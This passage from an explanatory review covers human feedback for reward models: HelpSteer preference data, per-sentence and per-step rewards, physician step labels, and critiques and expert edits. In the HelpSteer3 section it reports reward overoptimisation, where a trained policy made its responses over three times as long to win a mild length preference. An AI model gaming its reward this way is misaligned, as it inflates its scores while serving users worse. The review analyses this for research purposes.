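Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also explained each choice, in about four sentences on average. To train on these texts, Wang and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction. The reward model read the prompt and both responses, and learned to produce the annotator's explanation, followed by the verdict. To test whether the reasons helped, they trained further models with parts of the text removed:

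| Text the model learned to produce | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Explanation and verdict sentence | 88.1% |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4% |
| Only which response is better | 90.0% |

The written reasons made the reward model worse, and even the version without them did worse than the Bradley-Terry and regression models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why one response is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. The loss may also be a cause. An explanation with its verdict runs to about 480 characters, and only one word names the winner, so nearly all of the training goes into imitating the annotator's prose.

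Adding more explanations, up to three per pair, raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.1%, mostly on the subtle comparisons that resembled the training data. The researchers warn that they had only about 6,600 free-form examples on general topics, and that more structured reasons or another domain could lead to a different conclusion. The experiment did not test cases such as a lawyer explaining why a clause is void, where the explanation contains knowledge that a model may not be able to infer from the choice alone.

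The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. A language model classified 61% of the explanations as citing correctness and only 6% as citing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Style may influence people who don't write about it or don't notice its effect.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, put strength, the "neither" option and written reasons into a much larger data set and recruited specialists for more than half of it. The data set has 40,476 pairs:

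| Subset | Pairs | Requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | no specific expertise |
| Code | 8,857 | work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual (13 languages) | 8,063 | fluency in the language |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | a degree in a relevant subject |

The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and two of 17 models answered each one. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. The guidelines required them to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so doctors and lawyers had no special role. The largest open data set of this kind with specialist judgements therefore omits several fields where a wrong answer does the most harm.

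Three to five people judged each pair independently. They could search the web but not consult a language model. Each chose a strength from −3 to 3, or "neither response is valid", and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. (A companion data set contains longer feedback on the same responses.) Wang and colleagues then processed the votes as follows:

1. If anyone had chosen "neither response is valid", they removed the pair.
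2. They kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the rest.
3. If those three still spanned more than two points, they removed the pair.
4. They averaged the three votes and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs that came out at zero stayed in the published data but not in the training of reward models.

Filtering reduces votes of 1, 2, 2 and −3 to 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and give a final label of 2. The procedure discards the −3 whether it was a slip or came from the one engineer who noticed that the code deletes the wrong file. In the earlier data set, this kind of filtering improved the reward model by about a point on RewardBench. It also accounts for part of the high agreement reported for the new one (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

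Different groups of annotators also used the scale differently. Labels clustered around −2 and 2 in the general, STEM and code subsets, which one company managed, and around zero in the multilingual subset, which another company managed. The second company's annotators may have been more cautious, or its prompts may have been easier. With a strength-weighted loss, the group that gives stronger ratings has more influence on the reward model.

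### What the reward models learned

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the strength-weighted loss and evaluated them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct response above a subtly wrong one, including when the wrong one is longer or has more formatting. JudgeBench tests whether the model can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

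| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All four subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General only | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM only | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |

The paper reports a gain of about ten points over the best earlier reward models, which had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. Part of the gain comes from a newer starting model. When the researchers trained the same model on HelpSteer2-Preference, the new data's advantage shrank to about five points on each benchmark.

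None of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialists, because the subsets differ in their prompts, guidelines and number of pairs as well as their annotators. The STEM subset, with about a quarter as many pairs as the general one, did slightly better on RM-Bench and slightly worse on JudgeBench. To measure the effect of expertise, specialists and non-specialists would have to judge the same pairs under the same guidelines, with a separate reward model trained on each group's judgments.

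The code subset shows how much annotation instructions can matter. Software engineers labeled it, yet the reward model trained on it was less accurate on code in RM-Bench (65.5%) than the one trained on STEM pairs (68.5%). Wang and colleagues say this is probably because the engineers were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks measure only correctness. The engineers may therefore have judged well by the broader standard they were given.

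### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model writes an analysis of the responses before it gives its scores. Wang and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning. For a pair of responses, the reward was

$$R = -100\,I - |\hat h_1 - h_1| - |\hat h_2 - h_2| - |\hat p - p|$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the annotators' helpfulness ratings, $p$ is their preference on a six-step scale, the hats mark the model's predictions, and $I$ is 1 if the output has the wrong format. A model that misjudges one rating by a point and the preference by another earns −2. The text of the analysis has no term in the formula. Training favours any analysis that leads to accurate numbers, whether or not it resembles what an annotator wrote, so the human justifications play no part.

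This avoids the waste of imitating prose, and it worked better. The best generative models reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. Averaging the scores from 32 analyses of each item raised these to 85.5% and 78.6%. Much of this ability came from the starting model, which developers had already trained to reason at length. The same procedure reached only 72.5% and 53.4% when it started from the non-reasoning Llama model. The comparison with the Bradley-Terry models, which all started from that Llama model, therefore doesn't show what writing an analysis adds by itself.

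A single judgement from such a model also takes more than a hundred times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score. This makes these models impractical for RLHF, where the reward model has to score a very large number of responses. The researchers recommend them for small evaluations.

### A policy that learned to write at length

For RLHF, Wang and colleagues therefore used the Bradley-Terry models. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a reinforcement learning method that samples four responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. With the reward model trained on the general, STEM and code subsets, Llama's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Its score on WildBench, a set of 1,024 varied user requests, rose from 52.5 to 60.0. With the multilingual reward model, which was the most accurate on RM-Bench, the Arena Hard score rose only to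 69.8.

The first policy's responses had also become 3.4 to 3.8 times as long. On WildBench they averaged about 13,100 characters, up from 3,800. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the policy added a guide to the notation, an explanation of the example, a list of software and tips for composing. In the training data, preferred responses had been only 9–19% longer than rejected ones. This resembles reward overoptimisation, because the policy extended a mild preference for length far beyond anything the annotators had seen. Training with the multilingual reward model, whose data had a length difference of under 4%, left response length almost unchanged.

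LLM judges scored all these tests, and such judges often favour longer answers too, so the gains may partly reflect length. The paper reports no human evaluation of the trained policies. Preferred responses were longer by 8.7% in the general subset, 10.6% in the STEM subset and 19.4% in the code subset, where the annotators were working programmers. Recruiting specialists therefore did not remove the preference for length, although the request for well-commented code may explain some of the code result. Wang and colleagues suggest that the elaborate responses suit beginners, who may have been common among the general annotators because they were not selected for expertise, but the length difference was smallest in the general subset, which is evidence against this explanation.

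## Marking the step or passage where a response goes wrong

A rating of a whole answer doesn't show which sentence is at fault. In standard RLHF, the reward model's score for the whole response is given as one reward at the last token, and the training algorithm has to infer which of several hundred tokens deserve it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Training can solve it only statistically, over many responses: those with the faulty sentence score lower on average, so the sentence slowly becomes less likely. An expert who has already found the fault can mark where it is, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer its location.

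### A reward for each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had crowd workers highlight errors in answers to factual questions. The workers marked passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and passages that the supplied Wikipedia text contradicted or did not support. They marked missing information on the answer as a whole, because an omission has no place in the text. The researchers trained one reward model for each of the three error types and combined them into a dense reward, which pays out during the response instead of only at the end. The reward for token $t$ is

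$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score of segment $j$ for error type $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that error type, and $T_j^k$ is the segment's last token. The second term is the usual KL penalty, applied at each token.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy's answer begins with the claim that water takes longer to boil there, which the factuality model marks as false. The second sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence scores 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, for a total of −0.2. The second scores 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for the completeness of the whole answer, for a total of 1.1. An ordinary reward model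 gives the whole answer a single score, here −0.35.

PPO compares these rewards with the output of a value model, which predicts how much reward is still to come. If a false sentence earns less than predicted, the full shortfall counts against the sentence's last token. Without further discounting, the shortfall is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each token further back. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the value that Wu and colleagues used, 36% of the shortfall counts against a token 20 places earlier, and none counts against tokens after the false sentence.

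A first experiment tested only the placement of the reward. An existing toxicity detector scored GPT-2's output, either once per response or after every sentence. Training reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per response and to 0.081 with one per sentence. Sentence-level rewards also kept the text more fluent. Both setups used the same detector, so the gain came from the placement of the rewards, apart from any effect of training settings, which the researchers tuned separately.

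For the factual questions, Wu and colleagues also collected comparisons from the same workers and trained a second policy on them. Marking errors in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers. On 200 test questions, people preferred the policy trained on marked errors 61 times (30.5%) and the policy trained on comparisons 49 times (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce that gap. The evidence is stronger for completeness, where the policy trained on marked errors won 39 times and lost 19.

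Separate rewards also conflict with each other. The policy copied long passages from Wikipedia when trained without the relevance model, and its answers became about three quarters longer. Without the factuality model, it gave short, direct answers that were often made up.

### Labelling each step of a solution

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school arithmetic problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect.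 Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators. Their marks on 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels.

A process reward model reads the problem and the solution up to step $i$, and outputs a probability $p_i$ that the step is correct. With $c_i = 1$ for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[c_i \log p_i + (1 - c_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big]$$

If the model gives a step a score of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 when the label is "correct" and 0.92 when it is "incorrect". An outcome reward model can use the same loss, but every step in a solution gets the same label, based on whether the final answer was right.

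Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of failure, wrong final answers and faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was right:

| Method | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, with an outcome reward model choosing among 96 solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
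| Imitation, with a process reward model choosing among 96 solutions | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers as imitation did, but nearly twice as many of those answers were reached through bad reasoning. But the human step labels added little when an outcome reward model was available. That model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Arithmetic may be a special case, since a wrong step rarely leads to the right number.

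The researchers also used the process reward model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy generated 96 continuations, and the highest-scoring one became the next step. They then trained the policy on the finished solutions. This did no better than using the outcome reward model.

### PRM800K

The result looked different with harder problems and far more labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions to competition mathematics from a version of GPT-4. Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

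Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so marking a solution as wrong adds little information compared with marking where the error is. The researchers therefore showed annotators mostly "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current reward model had scored highly despite their wrong answers. In a simulation, selecting solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as selecting them at random.

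For each of 500 test problems, the process reward model chose the best of 1,860 solutions, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. An outcome reward model did worse, despite a training set about ten times as large. On recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per problem, the process model's choices were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. To rule out differences in the data as the cause, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model to label the same solutions both by step and by outcome, then trained smaller reward models on each kind of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every data set size. Lightman and colleagues never used the scores to train the model that writes the solutions, so the experiment shows that step labels help to select solutions, but not whether they help a model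 to write them.

### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores. Suppose a model works out a dose of paracetamol syrup for a child who weighs 20 kg:

1. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram. (0.95)
2. The child therefore needs 300 mg. (0.95)
3. The syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml. (0.60)
4. The child therefore needs 12.5 ml. (0.95)

Step 3 is doubtful because shops also sell a stronger syrup, with which 12.5 ml would be about twice the intended dose. Step 4 follows correctly from step 3, so it keeps its high score. The product of the four scores is 0.51 and their minimum is 0.60. Two other solutions show how the rules differ:

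| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one doubtful (0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Four steps at 0.80 each | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 each | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the solution with one doubtful step above the one with four fairly safe steps, while taking the minimum gives the opposite ranking. If each score is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is right. Labels that stop at the first mistake train a model to give this kind of score. Uesato and colleagues' labels instead cover all the steps so far, so the last score applies to the whole solution, and multiplying would count early doubts repeatedly.

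The product of the step scores tends to be lower for long solutions, even when no single step looks weak. Using the product or the minimum made little difference for Lightman and colleagues. With neutral steps counted as correct, selecting solutions by the product gave the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which takes its labels from symbolic chains of reasoning instead of annotators, uses the minimum.

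### Step labels without annotators

Much later work tries to avoid the human labels. A common method has a model complete a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer, such as 0.75 for 12 of 16. A threshold then turns the score into a label. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used such labels to train models that write software tests. The researchers checked 450 of the labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%.

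These labels measure whether the model can still succeed after a step, so a false step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it. *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that the method also needs a known final answer. It instead has a model verify each step several times and combines the verdicts, but repetition does not remove an error that the model makes every time.

Intermediate reasoning seems to be the hardest kind of step to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers. A stronger model's labels agreed closely with these on answers (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.82, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect), moderately on searches (0.52) and barely on intermediate reasoning (0.12). Reasoning steps made up a tenth of those checked.

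Labelling rules can also penalise correct specialist knowledge. *VersaPRM* (2025), which used synthetic data to extend process reward models beyond mathematics, counts a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort or an obscure reference. A step that correctly cites a rare drug interaction could therefore be marked bad.

### Physicians and clinical reasoning

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a well-documented study of specialist step labels in medicine. The researchers took questions with correct reasoning from seven medical data sets and used language models to insert errors of 14 types, such as removing a safety check or changing a number. In one example, the altered reasoning includes an invented blood test result at step 5, relies on it later, and still reaches the correct diagnosis, so a reward based only on the final answer would not have penalized the error.

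Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidates, and a second physician checked nearly all of the reviews. On a sample of 1,000 that physicians labelled twice independently, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps ($\kappa = 0.69$). Three language models then voted on the physicians' corrections, and the researchers discarded 1,600 candidates whose corrections received fewer than two votes. This rule removes physicians' mistakes, but it can also remove valid corrections that depend on knowledge the models lack.

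A process reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 13,740 of the resulting chains of reasoning, scored 86.6% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The best of 20 models given only instructions scored 75.4%, but none of the 20 had trained on the same artificial kinds of error. In matched comparisons, training on physician-reviewed labels raised the share of errors found by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on correct reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%. This is direct evidence that specialist review improves a reward model, though the test labels went through the same review, so part of the gain may come from learning the reviewers' standard. Zheng and colleagues measured how well the model detects errors, so their results do not show that a policy trained against it would reason better.

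Specialists may matter less for routine steps. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), experts checking medical calculations agreed with one another 85–96% of the time, depending on the part of the task, and with non-experts 67–91% of the time. A language model agreed with the experts 78–98% of the time, about as often as another expert did.

Other projects also ask clinicians to explain their judgments. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), annotators could mark a passage "uncertain" if it was plausible but lacked an important qualifier, and they explained every doubt in a short comment. The clinicians in *ASCENT* (2026) recorded the findings, the suspected disorders and the reason for suspecting them at each stage of a diagnosis.

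*FaithMed* (2026) uses step feedback in reinforcement learning. An LLM judge scores each step against criteria that a medical expert finalised. The policy gains only when a step scores higher than alternatives from a similar point in the case, so adding steps of average quality does not help.

### Where an error begins

Annotators often disagree about exactly where an error is. Wu and colleagues' annotators seldom highlighted the same words, but they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences, so the researchers assigned the reward for factual accuracy to whole sentences. Steps that follow a mistake are also hard to label. In the syrup example, if the child has the stronger syrup, step 4 is valid reasoning from a false premise. Uesato and colleagues would label it incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues would leave it unlabelled. If annotators judged each step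 only by what comes before it, they would label step 4 correct.

Omissions are even harder to mark, because the annotator has to attach the mark to a step that is present. Zheng and colleagues' reward model missed nearly half of the errors in which a necessary earlier step was absent, and about a third of those involving safety checks.

People are also less reliable on solutions that reach the right answer, where step labels would be most useful. In a study by Uesato and colleagues, two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution contained any mistakes. Most of the solutions were sound, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, and $\kappa$ was only 0.34. In the training data, which came from problems the model usually got wrong, $\kappa$ for the location of the first mistake was 0.915.

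Cost limits how many steps specialists can label. PRM800K used about 67 labels per problem. If a physician charges $150 an hour and spends six minutes on a ten-step solution, each label costs $1.50, and a data set of 800,000 labels would cost $1.2 million.

### Competition from checkable answers

Where a program can check the final answer, outcome rewards avoid most of this expense. Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens of human-written answer per problem for outcome supervision, compared with hundreds for a full solution, and the rate of wrong answers was similar. Developers now call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back a weakness that such checks had removed, because it is a learned judge that a policy can exploit. The paper instead proposes programmed checks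 on each step, derived from the input and output types the step declares.

Such checks work better for code and data processing than for medical consultations. A program can verify that a dose is a number in milligrams, but a doctor has to notice that the model's questions didn't cover the patient's liver disease.

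## Written critiques and expert rewrites

A doctor who notices that a model's advice ignores a patient's liver disease can point out the omission or write the missing advice. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* calls the first descriptive feedback and the second prescriptive feedback. Both can address omissions, which are hard to mark on a single step.

### A comment and a correction

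Suppose a user asks how to take paracetamol, and the model answers, "Adults in pain can take two 500 mg tablets every four hours." A pharmacist could write a critique:

> At this rate someone could take 12 tablets, or 6 grams, in a day. The limit is 4 grams. The answer should also warn that many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol.

The pharmacist could also edit the answer:

Adults in pain can take two 500 mg tablets every six hours, up to eight tablets in 24 hours. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, which counts towards the limit.

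Or the pharmacist could ignore the model's answer and write a new one, called a demonstration.

The critique gives a reason that also applies to other drugs with a daily limit, but a model has to work out how to act on it. The edit needs no interpretation, but it doesn't explain why "four" became "six".

Developers use written critiques and expert rewrites in four ways. They fine-tune the policy on the rewrites, treat each rewrite as preferred to the original, train separate models to write critiques and revise text based on them, or have a reward model read or write a critique before it scores a response.

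### What an edited pair can teach

Fine-tuning on a corrected answer $y^+$ minimises $-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$, which is a sum over the answer's tokens. Most of these tokens came from the model, so they already have a high probability. A token with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss, while a token the expert introduced, such as "six", adds 3.9 if the model gave it a probability of 0.02. Training therefore mostly corrects the words that the expert changed.

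Developers can also pair the edited answer with the original, $y^-$, and train a reward model or use DPO. In DPO, the score gap between the two answers is a difference between two sums over tokens. The terms for the shared opening are identical, so they cancel. If the first change is at token $k$, the gap is

$$\beta \sum_{t \ge k} \log \frac{\pi(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t \ge k} \log \frac{\pi(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}$$

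In the pharmacist's edit, everything up to "every" cancels. Matching words after the first change do not cancel exactly, because different text precedes them.

Two unrelated responses usually differ in tone, length and layout as well as correctness. If a warm answer with the right dose beats a curt one with the wrong dose, the reward model can learn only the sum of the weights on dose and tone, $w_d + w_t$. If an expert instead corrects only the dose in a response, the tone terms cancel and the reward gap between the original and the corrected version is $w_d$. Training on that pair can raise the weight on dose but not on tone.

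Edits can still share features that mislead a reward model. The pharmacist's version is longer than the original, and if most edits add text, the model can learn to prefer length. Because people write all the edits, it can also learn to prefer text that looks human-written.

An edit also keeps most of the original answer's plan. It can correct a dose, but if the whole answer rests on the wrong diagnosis, it can't show how a good doctor would have approached the consultation. A demonstration written from scratch can show this, though it takes more work and may be further from anything the model would write.

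### Learning from comments on summaries

Early language models were poor at acting on comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 models of several sizes to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time.

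The researchers then used the largest models to summarise Reddit posts. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback, works as follows:

1. An annotator describes the most important flaw in a model's summary.
2. A model writes five revised summaries, using the comment.
3. The same model answers whether each revision is an improvement, and the researchers keep the one with the highest probability of "yes".
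4. They fine-tune GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision directly from the post.

The 31 annotators were experienced but were not specialists in the posts' subjects. About 77% of their comments concerned missing information.

Human judges preferred the revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment, 63.9% when it had one, and 69.1% when it also selected the best of five. Much of the improvement came from asking for another attempt. The comments did direct the revisions towards the flaw that the annotator had named, which the model fixed 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it.

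The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which beat the original ones 83.2% of the time. Yet fine-tuning on the revisions worked about as well as fine-tuning on these better summaries. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions were easier to imitate. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had a lower average loss on the revisions (1.37) than on the human summaries (1.61).

### What a comment costs

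The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* cites this work for the claim that language feedback can be more efficient than scalar rewards. The study recorded how long each task took, which allows a rough test. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, a comment 182.5 seconds and a new summary 195.5 seconds. For 5,000 posts, the totals and results are:

| Human data | Annotation time | Output preferred to a human summary |
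|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 85 hours | 45.1% |
| Comments | 253 hours | 36.0% |
| Written summaries | 272 hours | 35.4% |
| Comments and comparisons | 339 hours | 50.8% |

Comparisons gave a better result than comments and took a third of the annotation time. But the two systems that used comparisons generated 64 summaries for each post and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, whereas the others generated only one. The comparison system also sampled from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, while the comment system started from the original GPT-3.

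Adding comparisons to comments raised the result by 14.8 percentage points and took 85 hours of work, while adding comments to comparisons raised it by 5.7 points and took 253 hours. Part of the larger gain comes from the extra computation. Even so, these figures support collecting both kinds of feedback if the budget allows, and do not support the claim that comments are more efficient.

The comparison between comments and written summaries is fairer, because the researchers fine-tuned the same model on each and sampled one summary per post. Comments took 7% less time and gave about the same result. These summaries had at most 48 tokens. Commenting on a two-page answer instead of rewriting it might save a specialist much more time, but the study did not test this.

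People also edit model outputs in their ordinary work. A lawyer who corrects a model's draft letter before sending it produces an edited pair without any extra annotation work. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) extract three signals from such data: the final text as an example to imitate, the final text as preferred to the draft, and the amount of editing as a quantity to minimise. They prove that the best signal depends on the user, the data and the model. In their two test domains, combining all three worked better than using any one alone.

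### The HelpSteer3 feedback and edit models

By 2025, open models followed instructions well enough to make separate critic and editor models practical. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques for *HelpSteer3* from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, specialists handled the science and code prompts, and three to five people reviewed each response. Each reviewer rated its helpfulness on a scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful and explained the rating in 2 to 10 sentences.

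The researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most closely and sent them to a separate group of annotators, who edited the response. They excluded responses from editing if most reviewers considered them perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, or not helpful at all, because they would have needed a complete rewrite. The final data contain critiques of 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461. On average, editing barely changed the length of general and scientific answers but made code answers about 35% longer, probably because annotators added comments and explanations.

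Some editors ignored the reviewers' critiques and made their own changes. When the researchers examined such disagreements, they found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors. The researchers suggest that editors had a reason to overlook serious faults, since fixing them meant more work. An expert paid to both find and fix errors could have the same incentive.

In one example, a reviewer complained that an answer on destination weddings included an unnecessary point about "unique experiences". The edit that the researchers labelled good removed that point. The one they labelled bad also deleted a point about the local economy and added that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad. That addition might well help a user, but the labels measure whether an edit follows the critique, which may differ from whether it improves the answer.

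Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one to write critiques and one to edit. The editor left about 30% of responses unchanged. The researchers suspect the token-by-token loss was responsible, because if an expert changes 20 tokens in a 400-token answer, a model that copies the original still gets roughly 380 tokens right. To correct this, they trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged copies, then used it to train the editor with reinforcement learning, which eliminated the unchanged copies.

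When a user sends a prompt, a third model writes a response and the trained critic writes ten critiques of it. The system discards any critiques that describe the response as perfect and passes up to three of the others to the trained editor, which writes the final answer. The model that wrote the first response does not change.

On Arena Hard, this raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8, and that of Nemotron, NVIDIA's own version of Llama, from 85.0 to 87.0. The researchers then generated eight responses per prompt with up to 16 useful critiques each, and used a reward model to pick the best edited answer, which raised Nemotron's score to 91.0. Picking the best of 16 unedited responses, with the same reward model and similar computation, gave 88.5. The researchers got the paper's headline score of 92.7 by using a newer model to pick the answers. In March 2025, that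 was slightly above the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1.

To find out whether the critiques mattered, the researchers trained another editor on the same data without them. Neither editor in this comparison had reinforcement learning:

| Nemotron's responses | Arena Hard (hard prompts) | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Edited without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
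| Edited with critiques | 86.4 | 64.4 |

Critiques seem to help on hard prompts, where an editor may not find the problem by itself. The gain of 1.9 points on Arena Hard is uncertain, though, because each score has a margin of error of about 1.5. On easier prompts, the editor did better without critiques. Critics and editors also need to be capable models. When the researchers used 8-billion-parameter versions to critique and edit the responses of an equally small model, its Arena Hard score fell from 18.3 to 15.8.

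LLM judges produced all these scores. In a small human evaluation of the scaled-up system, annotators rated its answer better than Nemotron's on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. On most of the 16, they rated it only slightly better. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 about 9% of the time.

The system's answers can also serve as demonstrations that teach a model to give the improved answer directly. Fine-tuning on them raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to 88.8 on Arena Hard. Much of that gain may come from imitating Nemotron, the stronger model that wrote the first responses. Nemotron itself improved from 85.0 to 88.4.

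### What professional writers changed

Fiction and essays have no checkable answer, and most annotators are not trained to judge them. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had professional writers edit 1,282 model-written paragraphs. The writers made more than 8,000 edits, removing clichés, ornate language, redundancy and needless explanation, and repairing clumsy sentences. They also objected when a paragraph stated outright what a reader should infer. The faults were much the same in text from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In blind rankings, other writers put the writer-edited versions first, model-edited versions second, and the originals last. The same researchers used the collection again in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025).

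Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of the paragraphs to train a small reward model on two tasks, predicting the scores and picking the edited version of a pair. They tested it on five sets of paired texts, along with OpenAI's o3, which received only instructions, and a commercial detector of AI-written text:

| Test set | Trained reward model | o3 | AI detector |
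|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI text (Synthetic Mirror) | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Same source as the training data (LAMP) | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Long texts, at least one by AI (Art or Artifice) | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| Two human texts (Style Mimic) | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Website visitors' choices (LM Arena) | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

The trained model's ten-point lead comes entirely from two of the five test sets. One resembles its training data, and on the other, an AI-text detector that doesn't measure quality scored 100%. On the remaining three, o3 did as well or better. The edits clearly taught the model something about the writers' standard, but it may also have learned to recognise AI prose.

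A test on new text gives better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the writers' edits to list the weak passages in a draft, rewrite each one and insert the replacements. The models produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the reward model's choice, with three writers judging each set. The average rank was 2.26 for the original, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the reward model's choice, where 1 is best. Random edits were only slightly better than no edit, so most of the improvement came from selecting among them.

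The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores differed by at most half a point, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The score gap therefore partly indicates how much better one version is.

Another limitation was that the model had seen only AI paragraphs before and after editing. The edits had taught it what to remove from a mediocre paragraph but not what outstanding writing looks like, so the researchers did not trust it to score excellent human prose. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors to the training data, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each assigned a score of 7.5.

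### Critiques inside a reward model

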